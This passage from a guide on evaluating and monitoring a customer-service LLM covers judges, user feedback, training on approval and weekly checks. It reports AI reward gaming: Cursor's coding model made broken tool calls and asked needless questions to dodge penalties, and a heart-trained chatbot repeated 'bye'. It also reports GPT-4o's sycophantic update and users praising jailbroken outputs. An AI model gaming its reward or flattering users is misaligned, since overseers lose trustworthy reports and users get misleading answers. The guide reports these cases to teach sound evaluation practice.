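where *m* is the size of the sample, *s* is the standard deviation of the weighted errors, *z* sets the level of confidence and ε is the highest acceptable error rate. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the cost by 78.5% compared with using people for everything, while keeping errors below 5%. The method treats human labels as correct, which is safer for mathematics than for the tone of a refusal.

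A judge can also miss many failures even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose the refund shop accepts every pass from its judge and has the support lead check every flag. The judge misses about 250 of the 1,200 failures in 10,000 conversations, so only 2.5% of the final labels are wrong, but a fifth of the failures are missed. The shop should set its limit on the share of failures missed, and have the support lead read some of the conversations that the judge passed.

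For the refund shop, a reasonable division of work would be:

| Task | What synthetic data may do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Supply test messages before launch and for rare combinations | Reading the traces and deciding what counts as a failure |
| Estimating how common a failure is | Supply judge labels for a statistical correction | Labelling a random sample of real conversations |
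| Testing whole conversations | Compare many versions with simulated customers | Repeating a smaller set with real people |
| Applying a written rule | Label most conversations | Writing the rule, settling unclear cases and checking a sample |
| Judging tone or an unfamiliar complaint | Suggest cases to review | Giving the verdict and the reason |
| Writing few-shot examples | Draft variations on a corrected case | Approving the decision in each example |
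| Fine-tuning | Supply most of the examples, especially for general skills | Providing examples from real customers and judging the final test |
| Retraining later versions | Add to the existing data | Preserving the original human data and checking rare cases |

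## User feedback and continued review after release

Once the refund assistant is live, real customers replace the simulated ones. Some click a thumbs-down, some ask the same question again, and some close the window without commenting. Collecting these reactions takes none of the support lead's time, but they mostly show whether customers were satisfied, not whether the assistant applied the refund policy correctly. A customer may be angry about a correct refusal or thank the assistant for a refund the policy doesn't allow.

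### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | Who is missing | How it can be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether the customer liked the answer enough, or disliked it enough, to click | Most customers | Flattery, or refunds that the policy doesn't allow |
| Edits to a draft | How much of the assistant's draft a person kept | Busy staff who send poor drafts unchanged | Short, vague drafts with little to correct |
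| Retries | Whether the first answer missed the point | Customers who give up after one try | Closing the conversation early |
| Complaints | Problems serious enough to report | Customers who don't know they are owed a refund | A complaint form that is hard to find |
| Abandoned sessions | Either a solved problem or a lost customer | Customers who keep trying without success | Needless questions that prolong the conversation |
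| Requests for a human | Lost trust, or a case too hard for the assistant | Customers who don't know they can ask | Hiding the option or ignoring the request |

Edits are available only where a person approves the text before it goes out, such as when support staff send the assistant's drafts under their own names. Abandoned sessions are the hardest to interpret, so it helps to check what the customer did next. T-Tech, for example, counted the customers who came back within 48 hours.

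hamel.dev advises teams to continue the trace past a request for a human, until the customer's problem is resolved. This includes recording the wait, the information the assistant passed on and what the human did with it. Otherwise a team can't see whether the assistant handed over too late or left the customer to explain everything again.

### Why ratings exaggerate unhappiness

Suppose 20% of the shop's customers are unhappy, 2% of all customers leave a rating, and unhappy customers are three times as likely to do so as happy ones. For simplicity, everyone who rates does so honestly. If a happy customer rates with probability *a*, then

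8,000 × *a* + 2,000 × 3*a* = 200,

so *a* is 1.43%.

| | Customers | Chance of rating | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy | 2,000 | 4.29% | 86 |
| Happy | 8,000 | 1.43% | 114 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

Unhappy customers leave 43% of the ratings, so the ratings overstate unhappiness by 23 percentage points. In general, if *u* is the true share of unhappy customers and *r* is how many times as likely they are to rate,

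share of negative ratings = *ru* / (1 + (*r* − 1)*u*).

The 2% doesn't appear in this formula. With ten times as many ratings, the margin of error would shrink from about seven points to two, but the estimate would still be 43%.

A change in which customers leave ratings can also look like a change in quality. Suppose the shop starts showing a rating box after every conversation, and unhappy customers are now only 1.5 times as likely as happy ones to use it. The share of negative ratings falls from 43% to 27%, although the assistant is no better.

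The shop would need to know *r* to solve the formula for *u*. If 43% of ratings are negative, then 27% of customers are unhappy if *r* is 2, but only 13% if *r* is 5. A customer survey wouldn't settle which figure is right, because people also choose whether to answer surveys. The support lead's labels on random conversations are a much better guide to the failure rate.

Ratings are more useful for finding conversations to read. In this example, all 86 conversations with a thumbs-down involve an unhappy customer, compared with one in five random conversations. The other 1,914 unhappy customers leave no rating, which is one reason to keep reading random conversations too.

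### Learning from what users write

In a written reply, a user can explain what went wrong. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. GPT-4o-mini, used to detect feedback automatically, found only 36% of the messages that contained it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

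User praise can be misleading. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than random ones. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Training on praised answers could therefore reinforce the wrong behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints make good training data. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting afresh from the original question. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on sets of 20,000 answers. With WildChat data, one model, Vicuna-7B, scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, when the rewrites used the complaints, and 6.38 when they didn't. On the longer, harder questions of WildBench, using the complaints lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it scored before fine-tuning. The researchers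 suggest that training a model to guess unstated wishes may make it worse at following clear instructions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is good and that automatic judges fail to recognise the improvement. They had a model plant errors in answers to 500 hard questions. One kind of error removed an essential detail, such as the condition in a database command, so that the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers, with different amounts of feedback:

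| Feedback | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| "Something is wrong" | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

In 1,000 real conversations, users' feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Even feedback equivalent to a thumbs-down helped. A judge then compared the revisions written with and without feedback. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge tended to reward improvements in style.

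The results for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. Software labelled each problem as fixed or not, and its labels agreed well with a person's on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). The measure also favours a model that has read the user's request, because a problem counted as fixed if the revision did what the user had asked. The study involved no model training, so it doesn't overturn the training results of Liu and colleagues, although a model judge graded those too and may have missed some improvements.

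Much of the feedback also applies only to the person who gave it. A model judged that only 48% of the feedback in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data should change the answer for everyone. If somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may still want bacon. Similarly, when one of the refund shop's customers asks for shorter replies, other customers may not want them.

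There is a way to train on replies without first sorting them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely a model finds each token of an answer before and after it sees the user's next message:

advantage = log π(token | conversation, next message) − log π(token | conversation).

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only one word. Given that objection, the model assigns lower probability to the words after "YES", so training makes it less likely to write them. An unrelated next message should change these probabilities very little.

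The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, by between 0.8 and 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding questions. The other two models mostly gained less than two points. These results are encouraging for unsorted data, but the refund shop would get more from 50 angry replies by giving them to the support lead, who can tell which refusals were wrong and which were correct but unpopular.

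### Training on approval

Meta has trained a chatbot on an even simpler signal, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether an answer will get a heart. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score closely tracked how often users gave hearts (a correlation of 0.95).

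The team then trained two new versions with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving hearts a small weight in one and a larger weight in the other. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages for the latter. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and both versions said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of the original chatbot's messages and 2.8% of those from the version with the larger weight, which sometimes said it repeatedly while the user was still talking.

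The reward model also penalized valid refusals. A refund assistant trained on thumbs-ups would likewise be rewarded for approving refunds that customers aren't owed.

What people do with an answer can be a better signal than whether they like it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a live trial, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

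Even so, the model learned to exploit the reward. The team had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team then started counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. The team noticed this because they were tracking how often the model edited code, and they changed the reward for edits. The refund shop could similarly track how often its assistant grants refunds, refuses them and hands customers over.

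### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of user approval making a model worse is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

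OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and given it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

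The update passed OpenAI's automatic tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

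The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said it would now block a release over problems such as sycophancy or deception, even if the live trial's results are good. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add a trial phase for volunteers who want to give feedback directly. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

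OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and because it had changed several things at once, outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. The live trial's failure is easier to understand, because the trial relied on ratings, users' preferences between answers and usage, which measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged. If the refund shop trained its assistant on ratings and then compared versions by their ratings, a version that gave everybody a refund would win. The support lead therefore has to grade some of each version's conversations against the policy.

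### A review routine

For a live application, hamel.dev recommends a full review of at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks. Between full reviews, it recommends reading 10 to 20 traces a week, chosen from unusually long conversations, repeated attempts and conversations that automatic checks have flagged. New applications need a full review every week until their failures settle into a pattern, while stable ones may need one only monthly. The team should also do a full review after a new feature, a change of model or prompt, a major fix, an incident or a surge in complaints.

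The refund shop can fit a monthly version into the support lead's ten hours by using the same conversations for several purposes:

| Work | Conversations a month | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Label random conversations, 50 a week | 200 | 5 h |
| Write full notes on some of these | 50 of the same 200 | 1 h 15 min |
| Read suspicious conversations, about a dozen a week | 50 | 2 h 30 min |
| Resolve disagreements with the judge and update the tests | – | 1 h 15 min |

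When the shop changes the model or the prompt, the developers should run their stored tests before the release, and the support lead should do that month's reading early, in the days just after the release. Any new failure then becomes another stored test.

Tests gradually become less useful. If every version passes the kettle test for months, the developers no longer learn anything new from it. They could make it harder, for instance by having the customer say that the water "stays cold" without mentioning a fault. If every version still passes, hamel.dev suggests running such tests less often or retiring them, starting with those that need an expensive judge. A cheap code check can run on every change, and a test for leaked addresses is worth running before each release even if it always passes, because a leak would be serious. Scores from a changed set of tests aren't comparable with old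 ones, so hamel.dev recommends tracking long-term progress through business measures such as how many customers leave.

The support lead's labels for the 200 randomly chosen conversations also show whether the judge still works, provided the support lead  assigns them without seeing the judge's verdicts. About 24 of these conversations will be failures. If the judge caught 19 of 24 failures in November and only 13 of 24 in January, the drop could be due to chance, but the 11 it missed in January would be worth reading at once.

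### Weekly checks and false alarms

The shop's managers may also want a warning as soon as the assistant gets worse. hamel.dev suggests investigating when the lower end of the confidence interval for the failure rate rises above a set limit. As Merad and colleagues point out, doing this with an ordinary interval after every batch eventually makes a false alarm almost certain. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year when nothing changes is

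1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

The monitors in their GLIDE library use a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of bounds designed to hold in every week at once. If the user accepts a 5% risk, that risk covers all the checks together, however many there are. After week *t*, the lower bound is

*L*ₜ = *R̄*ₜ − √[ (2(νₜη² + 1) / (*t*²η²)) × ln(1 + √(νₜη² + 1) / (2δ)) ],

where *R̄*ₜ is the average of the weekly failure-rate estimates, νₜ is the sum of their squared standard errors, δ is the accepted risk of ever raising a false alarm, and η determines in which week the bound is tightest. The monitor raises an alarm when *L*ₜ exceeds the limit. Each weekly estimate can come from PPI++, whose greater precision shortens the wait for an alarm.

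A bound that has to hold in every week must be further from the average. With 50 labels a week, the current judge, a 12% failure rate and η set for week 12, the distances for the refund shop would be:

| Week | Ordinary one-sided 95% bound, valid for one check | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points below the average | 14.0 points |
| 4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 26 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

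Suppose the limit is a 15% failure rate and a new version fails in 20% of conversations from its first day. An ordinary test of each week's data would have about a 30% chance of raising an alarm, so it would probably raise one within two or three weeks. The monitor would typically take about six weeks.

The delay is much longer if the assistant gets worse after a period of good performance, because the monitor averages the whole history. If the failure rate rises to 20% after 26 weeks at 12%, the average takes 16 weeks from the rise to pass 15%, and the alarm would typically come about 35 weeks after the rise. Merad and colleagues suggest averaging only recent weeks to make the monitor more sensitive. The shop could also restart the monitor with each new version of the assistant, but each restart adds another 5% risk of a false alarm.

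GLIDE's guarantee is approximate, and 50 labels a week is the recommended minimum, so the true risk may differ somewhat from 5%. The choice between the methods also depends on what the shop does after an alarm. If the support lead just reads 20 more conversations, a false alarm wastes an hour, and the faster weekly test is probably the better choice. If the shop takes the assistant out of service, it has more reason to accept the monitor's delay.
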